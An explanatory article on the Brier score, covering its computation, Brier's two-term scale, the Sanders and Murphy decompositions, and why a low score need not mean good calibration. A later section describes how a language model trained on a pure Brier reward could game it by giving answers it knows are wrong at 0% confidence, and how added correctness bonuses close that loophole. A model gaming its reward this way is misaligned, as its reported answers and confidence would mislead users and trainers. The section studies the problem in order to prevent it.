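# The Brier score as a measure of how well confidence matches correctness

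## How the Brier score is computed from confidence ratings

The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities come to actual outcomes. It averages the squared differences between them, so lower scores are better. Glenn W. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Psychologists now use it to assess people's confidence in their memories and quiz answers, and medical researchers use it to assess predictions of disease. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use it to score predictions about wars and elections, and AI researchers use it to assess the confidence that language models state in their answers.

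Many of these users want to know whether confidence matches correctness, which is a narrower question than how close the probabilities came to the outcomes. Someone who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about seventy right, and researchers call this match calibration. They often report a Brier score as if it measured only calibration. Whether that is a fair reading depends on what goes into the score.

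### From a rating to a score

To compute a Brier score, each confidence rating must be a probability, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%, that an answer is correct or that an event will happen. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in their review, *How to measure metacognition*, that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that used it. A researcher can check a rating of 0.7, however, against how often the person was right when giving that rating.

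Confidence ratings can be hard to convert into probabilities. In *Exploring Age-Related Metamemory Differences using Modified Brier Scores and Hierarchical Clustering*, Parlett-Pelleriti, Lin and colleagues (2019) had younger and older adults bet between 0 and 10 points on remembering each word in a list. A bet of 10 looks like 100% confidence, but a bold player and a cautious one can hold the same belief and bet differently. The researchers therefore replaced each bet with its rank among that player's own bets before scoring it. This makes players easier to compare, but a rank is no longer a probability that the player stated.

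The other ingredient is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct or the event happened, and 0 if not. For N ratings, writing c for the confidence and x for the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − x)²

Suppose someone answers five quiz questions and rates each answer.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 (right) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 (right) | −0.3 | 0.09 |
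| 3 | 0.8 | 0 (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 (right) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.15, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.23. More than half of the total comes from the third answer because squaring gives large gaps more weight. At 80% confidence, a wrong answer adds sixteen times as much to the total as a right one. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives an example of ten predictions about whether a stock will rise, with a Brier score of 0.218. Two of those predictions, 83% for a stock that didn't rise and 33% for one that did, account for just over half of that score.

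The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and outcome because the plain distance, though easier to read, gives people a reason to exaggerate, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Lower scores are better under both methods. If someone believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the plain distance gives them an average score of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so they do better by exaggerating. With squared distances, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average, while saying 100% still scores 0.30. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when its expected value is best only at the probability the respondent believes, and the Brier score has this property.

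The Brier score is 0 when someone is certain on every item and always right, and 1 when they are certain on every item and always wrong. Someone who gives 50% confidence every time scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, because each rating is off by 0.5, which is 0.25 when squared.

A person who guesses on a yes/no test and gives 50% confidence each time scores 0.25. On a test with four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and can give 25% confidence, which scores 0.5625 on each right answer and 0.0625 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models rate their own answers, uses this average as its baseline. A score of 0.20 is therefore better than guessing on a yes/no test but worse than guessing on a four-option one.

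ffrench-Constant and colleagues also had to decide what to do with questions that a model refused to answer. They entered a random answer at 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would flatter the models that refuse the hardest questions. Two researchers with the same transcripts and different rules for refusals would get different Brier scores.

Values between the landmarks are harder to interpret because the units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues suggest taking the square root. Expert forecasters on their benchmark scored 0.086, whose square root is about 0.29. A forecaster who said 71% for every event that happened and 29% for every event that did not would get about the same score.

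### Rain forecasts and the scale from 0 to 2

The formula above is a simplified version of the one in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had long disagreed about how to grade forecasts, and Brier was trying to settle the dispute. Under many grading systems, a forecaster could score better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by reporting what he expected. Brier wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

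Brier's version works for any number of categories. On each occasion, the forecaster divides a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes, such as rain and no rain. The squared differences between the forecast and the result (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others) are added up for each occasion, and the score is the average of these sums over all occasions. In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain give a score of 0.19.

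He compared this with a forecaster who cannot distinguish wet days from dry ones and so gives the same forecast every time. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30% for rain, which scores 0.42. A constant 20% scores 0.44. The actual forecaster did much better than either, so he had some skill at telling wet days from dry ones.

Brier's score runs from 0 to 2. The worst possible forecast is certainty of rain on a dry day, which is wrong by 1 on "rain" and wrong by 1 again on "no rain". With only two categories the second gap always mirrors the first, so the sum counts the same error twice. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) has the algebra in one line. With p for the forecast and x for the outcome:

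(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))² = 2(p − x)²

Brier's 0.19 is therefore 0.095 on the modern scale, and his 0.42 is 0.21. In a University of Virginia Library example, snow forecasts of 75% and 92% on two snowy days score 0.03445 with one term and twice that, 0.0689, with two.

Brier's sum is twice the single-term score only when there are two categories. Someone who puts 25% on each of four options gets 0.75 from Brier's sum. If they instead pick one option with 25% confidence and are right 25% of the time, their single-term score averages 0.1875, a quarter as much. The scores differ because Brier's sum includes the probabilities of all four options, while the single-term score includes only the confidence in the chosen one.

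Both scales are still in use. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gives the example of a 70% forecast for an event that then happens, which scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 on a scale where the worst score is 2.

A book chapter by members of that project mixes up the two scales. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power in Syria and a 40% chance of being ousted. For the case where he stays, the chapter writes out Brier's two-term sum, (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)², but gives the total as 0.16 instead of 0.32. For the case where he is ousted, it gives 0.36 instead of 0.72. Both printed totals are the scores from the modern single-term formula.

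The chapter and the site's FAQ use different scales. Together they give 0.16 for a correct 60% forecast and 0.18 for a correct 70% forecast, which makes the bolder forecast look worse. On a single scale, the scores are 0.32 and 0.18. Software can cause the same confusion. The University of Virginia Library notes that a function in the R package mclust halves Brier's sum by default. Before comparing two published Brier scores, it is worth recomputing one of them from a single forecast to check its scale.

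### An event in the world, or one's own answer

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is rating an event that will either happen or not. Two forecasters who both give 70% for the same place and day get the same score, because the outcome is the same for both.

Fleming and Lau treat "it will rain tomorrow" and "the correct answer is A" as probability judgments, and the formula is the same for both. They also note that in studies of confidence the outcome is the person's own performance. Suppose two people are asked for the capital of Australia and each is 60% sure of their answer. One writes Canberra, so the outcome is 1 and the squared gap is 0.16. The other writes Sydney, so the outcome is 0 and the squared gap is 0.36. Their confidence was the same, so the difference in score comes entirely from what they knew.

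On a single yes/no question, rating the probability of an event and rating confidence in one's own answer can give the same score. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain is in effect answering "dry" with 80% confidence, and either way the squared gap is 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one. The two ratings differ when one compares people. If rain falls on three days out of ten, every forecaster is scored against those same outcomes. But if one quiz player gets nine of ten questions right and another gets four, they are scored against different strings of ones and zeros, whatever confidence they state.

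Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making*, used Brier scores to assess both displayed probabilities and people's confidence. They analysed 324 students who judged whether simulated flight paths would stay clear of storms and rated their confidence in each judgment. Three groups also saw a displayed probability that the path would come too close. The experimenters built these displays to have Brier scores of about 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, which measure how well the probabilities matched whether the paths came too close. The students' own scores measure how well their confidence matched the correctness of their judgments. These averaged 0.24 without a display, and 0.22, 0.18 and 0.14 with the increasingly accurate displays.

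Parmar and Thomas describe the fall in the average score from 0.24 to 0.14 as an improvement in calibration. But the students with better displays had also become better at telling dangerous paths from safe ones, and correct decisions lower the score of anyone who is fairly confident. The average alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better calibration and how much from better decisions.

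### Four respondents

Three properties of a set of confidence ratings need separate names.

Calibration is how closely each confidence level matches its hit rate, the share of answers at that level that are correct. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives a simple example in which ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are correct, so calibration is perfect.

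Bias is mean confidence minus accuracy, where accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Positive bias indicates overconfidence, and negative bias indicates underconfidence. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a study of how people judge their own performance before and after a task, calculates bias this way.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, whatever the general level of confidence. Psychologists have several measures of it, including the gamma correlation and the area under a ROC curve.

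Suppose four respondents each answer the same 100 questions. The questions have several possible answers, since on a yes/no question anyone only 20% sure of their answer should switch to the other one. A gets 60 right and reports 60% confidence every time. B reports 100% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% on the other 50, of which 20 are right. C gives the same answers as B but reports 60% on the group with 40 right and 20% on the group with 20 right. D gets 90 right and reports 100% every time.

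| Respondent | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24 |
| B | 100% | 40 | 10 | 40 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 |
| B | 60% | 20 | 30 | 20 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.36 = 14 |
| C | 60% | 40 | 10 | 40 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 10 |
| C | 20% | 20 | 30 | 20 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.04 = 14 |
| D | 100% | 90 | 10 | 90 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 |

Dividing each respondent's total by 100 gives Brier scores of 0.24 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.10 for D.

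| Respondent | Brier score | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Bias | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.24 | 60% | 80% | +0.20 | 87% | 70% |
| C | 0.24 | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 47% | 30% |
| D | 0.10 | 90% | 100% | +0.10 | 100% | 100% |

A, B and C have the same accuracy and the same Brier score, but they are very different people to rely on. A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 60 answers are right. B can sort answers into a stronger half and a weaker half, but is overconfident by 20 percentage points in both. Answers B rates at 100% are right 80% of the time, and those B rates at 60% are right 40% of the time. C sorts answers as well as B does, but is underconfident by 20 points in both halves.

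D knows far more than the others but is overconfident by 10 points. Someone using these answers could take A's ratings as they are, subtract 20 points from B's and add 20 to C's. Subtracting 10 points from D's ratings would correct the overconfidence, but the ratings still wouldn't show which ten answers were wrong.

Researchers often warn about A's pattern in AI models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and hit rate) of zero, even though its right and wrong answers get the same ratings.

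### The common reading

A lower Brier score is usually interpreted as better calibration. Parmar and Thomas write, "The lower the BS, the better calibrated the confidence judgments." ffrench-Constant and colleagues also write that "lower values indicate better calibration", and they use the score as the primary metric of what they call a calibration benchmark. Parlett-Pelleriti and colleagues report that memory researchers also call the Brier score the "calibration index". Mengelkamp and Bannert (2010), in *Accuracy of confidence judgments*, describe the averaged squared difference between judgment and performance as a measure of "absolute accuracy", another name psychologists use for calibration.

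Brier scores can be misinterpreted. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a study of how well people spot AI-generated images, describes an overall Brier score of 0.259 as "moderate calibration accuracy". On the scale from 0 to 1, a participant who answered 50% for every image would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

The claim is partly right, because worse calibration can raise the Brier score. If A had said 80% throughout, with the same 60 answers right, A's score would have risen from 0.24 to 0.28 solely because of worse calibration. But if the score measured only calibration, A, B and C would be equally well calibrated, and D would be better calibrated than A, even though A's stated confidence matches the hit rate exactly.

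Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists "A low Brier score indicates good calibration" as one of five common mistakes in medical research. Fleming and Lau treat calibration as one of several components that add up to the score.

In 1950, Brier checked how well stated probabilities matched outcomes separately from computing his score. He grouped a run of 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and looked up how often it had rained in each group. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that even a good match between forecast and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0% or 100%.

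## What can be proved about a lower score and better calibration

Brier described only in words how his score was related to calibration. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders put the relation into a formula in 1963, and in 1973 Allan Murphy gave it the form that most researchers now use. Both formulas can be derived with a few lines of algebra about a single answer.

### A single answer

Write q for the chance that an answer is right and p for the confidence that the person states. With probability q the answer is right and the squared gap is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is wrong and the squared gap is p². The expected score is therefore

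q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part does not contain p, so nothing the person states can change it. The second part is a square, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Only stating q therefore gives the lowest expected score. In the earlier example, where the answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 60% or 80% instead of 70% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

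This completes the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson take q to be the forecaster's belief, which can differ between forecasters for the same event.

If q is a person's belief, the identity shows that she expects to score best by stating it. The algebra also holds if q is the actual long-run frequency, but it then gives the score she will really get on average, and honesty doesn't guarantee that this score will be good. For example, someone who honestly states 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time is badly calibrated and will average 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

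The squaring matters here. If the score were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

For a given q this is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at one end. Above q = 0.5 the line slopes down and the best rating is 100%. Below 0.5 it slopes up and the best rating is 0%. A person who gives an answer a 51% chance does best by claiming certainty, and at exactly 50% all ratings do equally well. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hoped to beat his system by putting down only zeros and ones would be "fooling nobody but himself". By the identity, rounding 70% up to 100% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score.

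Strict propriety guarantees that honest ratings get the best expected score, but someone who shades every rating by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to their expected average. They would need a great many answers to notice the difference.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite this property in support of the score, just after writing that lower values indicate better calibration. The proof does support that reading as long as q stays fixed, because it compares different ratings of the same answer. It doesn't compare people whose answers have different chances of being right. Two people who both state exactly the right probability, one for answers with a 60% chance and the other for answers with a 90% chance, have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.09. Neither has any miscalibration at all, and the gap between them comes entirely from q(1 − q).

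### Sanders's two parts

Nobody can observe q for a single answer, which simply turns out right or wrong. What a researcher can observe is a hit rate. Take all the answers that a person gave at one confidence level c, and let h be the share of them that were right. A share h of these answers has a squared gap of (1 − c)² and a share 1 − h has a squared gap of c². The sum has the same form as before, with h in place of q, so

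average score at this level = h(1 − h) + (c − h)²

This is no longer an expectation. It is an exact account of what happened, and it holds for any set of answers without any assumption about chance. To get the score for the whole set, weight each level by its share w of all the answers and add up:

Brier score = Σ w h(1 − h) + Σ w (c − h)²

The first sum, the within-level variance, is the average variance of the outcomes within each level. It is 0 if every level contains only right answers or only wrong ones, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the answers at every level are right. The second sum, the calibration term, is the weighted mean squared gap between confidence and hit rate.

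Respondent B from the earlier example gave 100% confidence on fifty answers, of which 80% were right, and 60% on the other fifty, of which 40% were right. The within-level variance is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is 0.20. The confidence is 20 percentage points too high at both levels, so the calibration term is 0.2² = 0.04. The two terms add up to 0.24, the same score calculated earlier from the individual squared gaps.

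Each part has several names in the literature. Sanders called the within-level variance "resolution", a word that Murphy later used for something else, so Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a review of these formulas for psychologists, calls it the "Sanders resolution". Others call it "sharpness" or "refinement loss". Many call the calibration term "reliability", which is awkward because a perfectly reliable forecaster then has a reliability of zero.

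### Murphy's three parts

The within-level variance still combines how often a person is right with how well the person's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Murphy's formula pulls these apart. Let a be accuracy, which is the weighted average of the hit rates, so a = Σ w h. Expanding the square gives

Σ w (h − a)² = Σ w h² − a²

The left-hand side is the resolution, which measures how far the hit rates at the different levels spread around overall accuracy. The within-level variance is a − Σ w h². Replacing Σ w h² with resolution + a² gives

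within-level variance = a(1 − a) − resolution

The product a(1 − a) is the uncertainty term. Putting this into Sanders's formula yields Murphy's:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty term

Murphy's derivation is longer and uses repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) reaches the same result in two lines by citing the law of total variance. Under this law, the variance of a whole set is the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the group averages.

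For the four respondents the terms are as follows.

| Respondent | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

B and C each have hit rates of 80% and 40%, both 20 points from their accuracy of 60%, so their resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. This gain from sorting their answers exactly offsets the loss from confidence that is 20 points too high or too low. A and D each used a single confidence level, so each has only one hit rate and a resolution of zero.

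A's record resembles an example in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024). Home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season. A forecaster who gave the home team a 53% chance before every game would have been well calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which game to bet on. Their Brier score would have been 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.249, which consists entirely of the uncertainty term.

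Resolution uses confidence levels only as labels, so, as Yates points out, one could calculate it even if the categories weren't numbers. Suppose one market analyst's stocks rise 20% of the time when he says 20% and 70% of the time when he says 70%. A second analyst's stocks always rise when he says 20% and never rise when he says 70%. Yates would hire the second analyst, because an investor could make a fortune by betting against his forecasts.

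If both analysts use their two numbers equally often, the first has a Brier score of 0.185 and the second has 0.565, which is far worse than saying 50% every time. The score is a poor guide to which analyst has more information, but it fairly indicates what happens to a client who takes the numbers at face value, as a client with no track record to consult must.

Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Pooling ratings of 71% and 78% into one band, and using the band's average, leaves a small remainder. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert used five bands to pool forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the one before. The sum of Murphy's terms differed from the true score of 0.139 by 0.00007.

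### When a lower score does mean better calibration

Siegert also found a way to interpret the three terms with almost no algebra. It involves scoring the same answers three times, first with the person's original ratings, then with each rating replaced by the hit rate at its level, and finally with every rating replaced by overall accuracy. The calibration term is the first score minus the second, the resolution term is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty term is the third.

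For B the three scores are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.24. For D, whose single level of 100% becomes 90%, they are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09. So the calibration term is exactly how much a person could have lowered their score by stating the hit rates as their confidence, without changing their answers or how they sorted them.

In this case the common reading of the Brier score is correct, and a lower score always means better calibration. The answers have not changed, so accuracy and the uncertainty term stay the same. Each group of answers keeps its hit rate, so resolution also stays the same. Any change in the score therefore equals the change in the calibration term. The same holds for any relabelling that keeps the groups distinct, such as subtracting 20 points from each of B's ratings.

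More generally, Sanders's formula gives a rule for comparing any two sets of ratings:

change in Brier score = change in calibration term + change in within-level variance

Calibration has improved exactly when the score has fallen by more than the within-level variance has. If the within-level variance is the same in both sets, the difference in score equals the difference in calibration. The within-level variance is the same when resolution and the uncertainty term are both unchanged or change by equal amounts.

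D has a lower score than A but is worse calibrated. Its score is lower by 0.14, but its within-level variance is lower by 0.15 (0.09 against 0.24), so its calibration term must be higher by 0.01.

The inference can also fail for one person answering the same questions with the same accuracy. Suppose B starts giving 60% for all hundred answers, which makes B's record identical to A's. The calibration term and resolution both drop from 0.04 to 0, so the Brier score is still 0.24. A trainer who had set out to improve B's calibration would have succeeded completely, but B's ratings would have lost all their information about which answers to trust, and the score would not have changed.

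The score can even get worse when calibration improves. If B had started only 10 points overconfident, with confidences of 90% and 50%, the calibration term would have been 0.01 and the score 0.21. Switching to 60% throughout would then have produced perfect calibration but a worse score of 0.24.

If two people rate the same events and neither ever varies their rating, the one with the lower score is better calibrated. With a constant confidence c, the resolution is zero, and on events that happen with frequency a the score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The first term is the same for both people, so only the second, which measures calibration, can separate their scores. In Brier's example, it rained on three days in ten. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on the modern scale and a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.22, and the difference of 0.01 is (0.2 − 0.3)². Yates suggests applying the label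 "no skill" to any constant forecaster, but he notes that choosing a good constant takes considerable knowledge. For example, choosing a good constant for the chance that a borrower will default requires knowing roughly how often people default, and a banker will choose a much better one than a layperson.

Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no strictly proper score can give all such guessers the same expected score, so no single number can stand for "no skill". Their proof covers scores that average a separate score for each forecast. A strictly proper score makes honesty the unique best policy, so the expected score must be lower at c = a than at any other constant c, and therefore cannot be the same for every c.

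The calibration term can't be larger than the Brier score under any conditions, because the rest of the score is a variance, which is never negative. At a score of 0.01, the typical gap between confidence and hit rate (the square root of the calibration term) is therefore at most 10 points. Very low scores are an exception to Hoessly's warning against reading a low score as good calibration. But at a score of 0.20, the limit is 45 points, which rules out almost nothing.

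### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, note that a statistician can in principle always correct calibration after the fact, but that no such correction improves resolution. A record of B's past answers is enough to replace B's 100% with 80%, but splitting A's hundred identical ratings into a stronger half and a weaker half requires finding out something about the questions.

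*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which a forecaster who states the correct probability five times out of six scores slightly worse than someone who always states the average. The probability of an event is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 100% when the probability is 55%. The forecaster's score is the calibration term (0.034) minus the resolution (0.029) plus the uncertainty (0.21), or about 0.215. Always saying 30%, the average, scores 0.21. If the forecaster said 55% instead of 100%, the score would fall to 0.181.

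Even when the calibration term is zero, there can still be error about individual answers. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves a general form of Sanders's split and separates out what he calls grouping loss, the part of the error that comes from lumping together cases that could have been told apart using the available information.

For example, suppose that half of A's answers really had an 80% chance of being right and the other half a 40% chance, as B's sorting would suggest, and that A could have known which were which. A's rating of 60% would then be right for the hundred answers as a whole but 20 points off on each one. These errors cancel within the group, so the calibration term is zero, but they still add 0.04 to A's Brier score. This 0.04 is the grouping loss, and it equals the resolution that A missed out on.

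### Why accuracy enters the score

In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains. Yates attributes this term to "nature" and says that comparisons of skill should use only the remaining terms. In his example, one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another has 0.23, but only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second one's. The uncertainty terms are therefore 0.09 and 0.2475, and subtracting them leaves +0.04 for the first diagnostician and −0.0175 for the second. The first did worse than someone who gave every patient in the same pool the average rate of disease, and the second did better.

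When people rate confidence in their own answers, however, the uncertainty term depends on their accuracy. The event is, in Yates's wording, "my indicated answer is correct", so its frequency is the person's accuracy, a, and the uncertainty term is a(1 − a). D knew more than A and got ninety answers out of a hundred right, which makes D's term 0.09.

Subtracting the uncertainty term here removes the person's knowledge from the comparison, which is reasonable if the question is only about confidence. It also reverses the ranking of the four respondents, with A, B and C at 0 and D at +0.01. The result is still the calibration term minus resolution, so A, who is perfectly calibrated, and B, who is miscalibrated but partly sorts right answers from wrong ones, get the same score.

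The uncertainty term is also an odd measure of knowledge, since a(1 − a) is the same for an accuracy of 10% as for 90%. Suppose a student gets 10% of the answers right on an open-ended test and states 10% confidence each time. Her Brier score is 0.09. After studying hard, she gets half of them right and states 50% each time. She is as well calibrated as before and answers five times as many questions correctly, but her score has worsened to 0.25.

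### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The proof that honest confidence minimizes the expected Brier score takes the answer as given, so it doesn't address which answer to give. When a person states their confidence honestly, the expected score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer is right. This is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong.

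Someone who is 60% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra can write "Canberra, 60%" and expect a score of 0.24. If she writes "Paris, 0%", she scores a perfect 0, and she has still reported her confidence honestly. If she did this on every question, her accuracy, calibration term and uncertainty term would all be 0, and her Brier score would be the same as that of someone who knew every answer.

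On a yes/no question, the Brier score gives no incentive to choose the more likely answer. A person who thinks "yes" is 60% likely can answer "yes" at 60% or "no" at 40%, and both have an expected score of 0.24. With four options the incentive is worse, because the least likely option has the lowest expected score, which is the best one.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected reward with correctness added (higher is better) |
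|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0% (known to be wrong) | 0 | 0 |

A model could get a perfect Brier score of 0 on a four-option test like the one by ffrench-Constant and colleagues by choosing an option it has correctly ruled out on each question and stating 0% confidence. Ruling out one option is usually much easier than finding the right one.

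Few people would sit an exam this way. The problem is more serious when the score is a training signal, because a training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted to train language models to answer correctly and state accurate confidence at the same time, and they raised the worry that a model might learn to give answers certain to be wrong. Their reward adds a point for being correct. With x = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

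reward = x − (p − x)²

The expected value of x is q, and the expected squared error is the identity from the start of the section, so

expected reward = q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the best rating is still p = q. With an honest rating the expected reward is q², which rises with q over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. The order of the options is reversed in the table's last column, where the answer known to be wrong comes last. "Canberra, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for "Paris, 0%".

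*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward differently. It starts from a model that answers only if its confidence reaches some threshold, and averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The paper writes the result as 2px − p². The two forms are equal because x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

The thresholds can be thought of as prices. For every price t between 0 and 1 there is a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is right, and the person buys every ticket that costs less than p. Averaged over prices, her profit is px − p²/2, which is half of the reward above. If she overstates her confidence, she buys some tickets for more than they are worth to her, and if she understates it, she misses some that cost less than they are worth. If her answer has no chance of being right, no ticket is worth buying and her profit is zero.

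Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the squared error. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward for an honest rating is (1 − λ)q + λq². This increases with q over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if λ is at most 1, so equal weighting is the largest weight on squared error that always favours the likelier answer. With λ = 2, the expected reward is negative for every q between 0 and 50%, so a person whose best answer has a 40% chance of being correct would do better to give an answer they know is wrong and rate it at 0%.

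Adding a bonus for correctness does not repair every strictly proper score. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, also makes honesty the unique best policy. But its penalties have no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that a finite bonus works only if the score satisfies a bound that the logarithmic score breaks. With a bonus of 1 and natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores better on average than an honest best answer whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

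Damani and colleagues' own reward is at the limit, and Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object to that in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Right and wrong answers stated at 0% confidence both earn 0, so the worst reward for being right equals the best reward for being wrong. They suspect that this makes training unstable. There is some reason to agree, because q² rises slowly near 0. A model that raises its chance of being right on a hard question from 0 to 10% gains only 0.01, while going from 80% to 90% gains 0.17. Xuan and colleagues tried λ = 1/3, which raises the first gain to 0.07.

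Their other proposal always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one. A right answer receives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − p)²), which is never below 1, and a wrong one receives −β₂p², which is never above 0. This closes the loophole, but it rewards honest ratings only if the two weights are equal. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best rating of β₁q / (β₁q + β₂(1 − q)), which is q only when β₁ = β₂. If the penalty for wrong answers is twice as heavy, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 54% confidence.

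## How measures of bias, discrimination and self-assessment accuracy differ from the Brier score

The Brier score depends on whether people are overconfident, whether they can pick out their own mistakes, and how much they know. Psychologists and AI researchers also use narrower measures to study either of the first two separately.

### Signed bias and expected calibration error

The simplest of these measures is signed bias, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 0 for A, +0.20 for B, −0.20 for C and +0.10 for D. It distinguishes B from C, who have the same Brier score, but it compares only two averages, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a fifth respondent gives 90% confidence on fifty answers and 50% on another fifty, and gets 70% of each group right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bias is zero, although confidence differs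 from accuracy by 20 points in each group.

The sign of the bias indicates overconfidence or underconfidence only when people rate their own answers. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, has a bias of −0.30. He isn't underconfident, because he is always certain that it won't rain.

AI researchers often report expected calibration error instead. With w for the share of answers at a confidence level, c for the level and h for its hit rate:

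expected calibration error = Σ w |c − h|

Gaps at different levels can't cancel here, so the fifth respondent gets 0.20 instead of zero. A to D get 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. B and C again get the same value because the formula drops the sign of each gap.

The calibration term in the Brier score uses the same gaps but squares them, which changes how much a few large errors count. Someone who is 5 points off on all of a hundred answers has an expected calibration error of 0.05, and so does someone who is exactly right on ninety and 50 points off on ten. Their calibration terms are 0.0025 and 0.025, a tenfold difference. In general,

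|bias| ≤ expected calibration error ≤ √(calibration term)

The first inequality holds because errors of opposite sign can only shrink a total when they cancel, and the second because the average size of the errors is never larger than the square root of the average squared error. All three are 0.20 for B, whose ratings are off by the same amount in the same direction at both levels.

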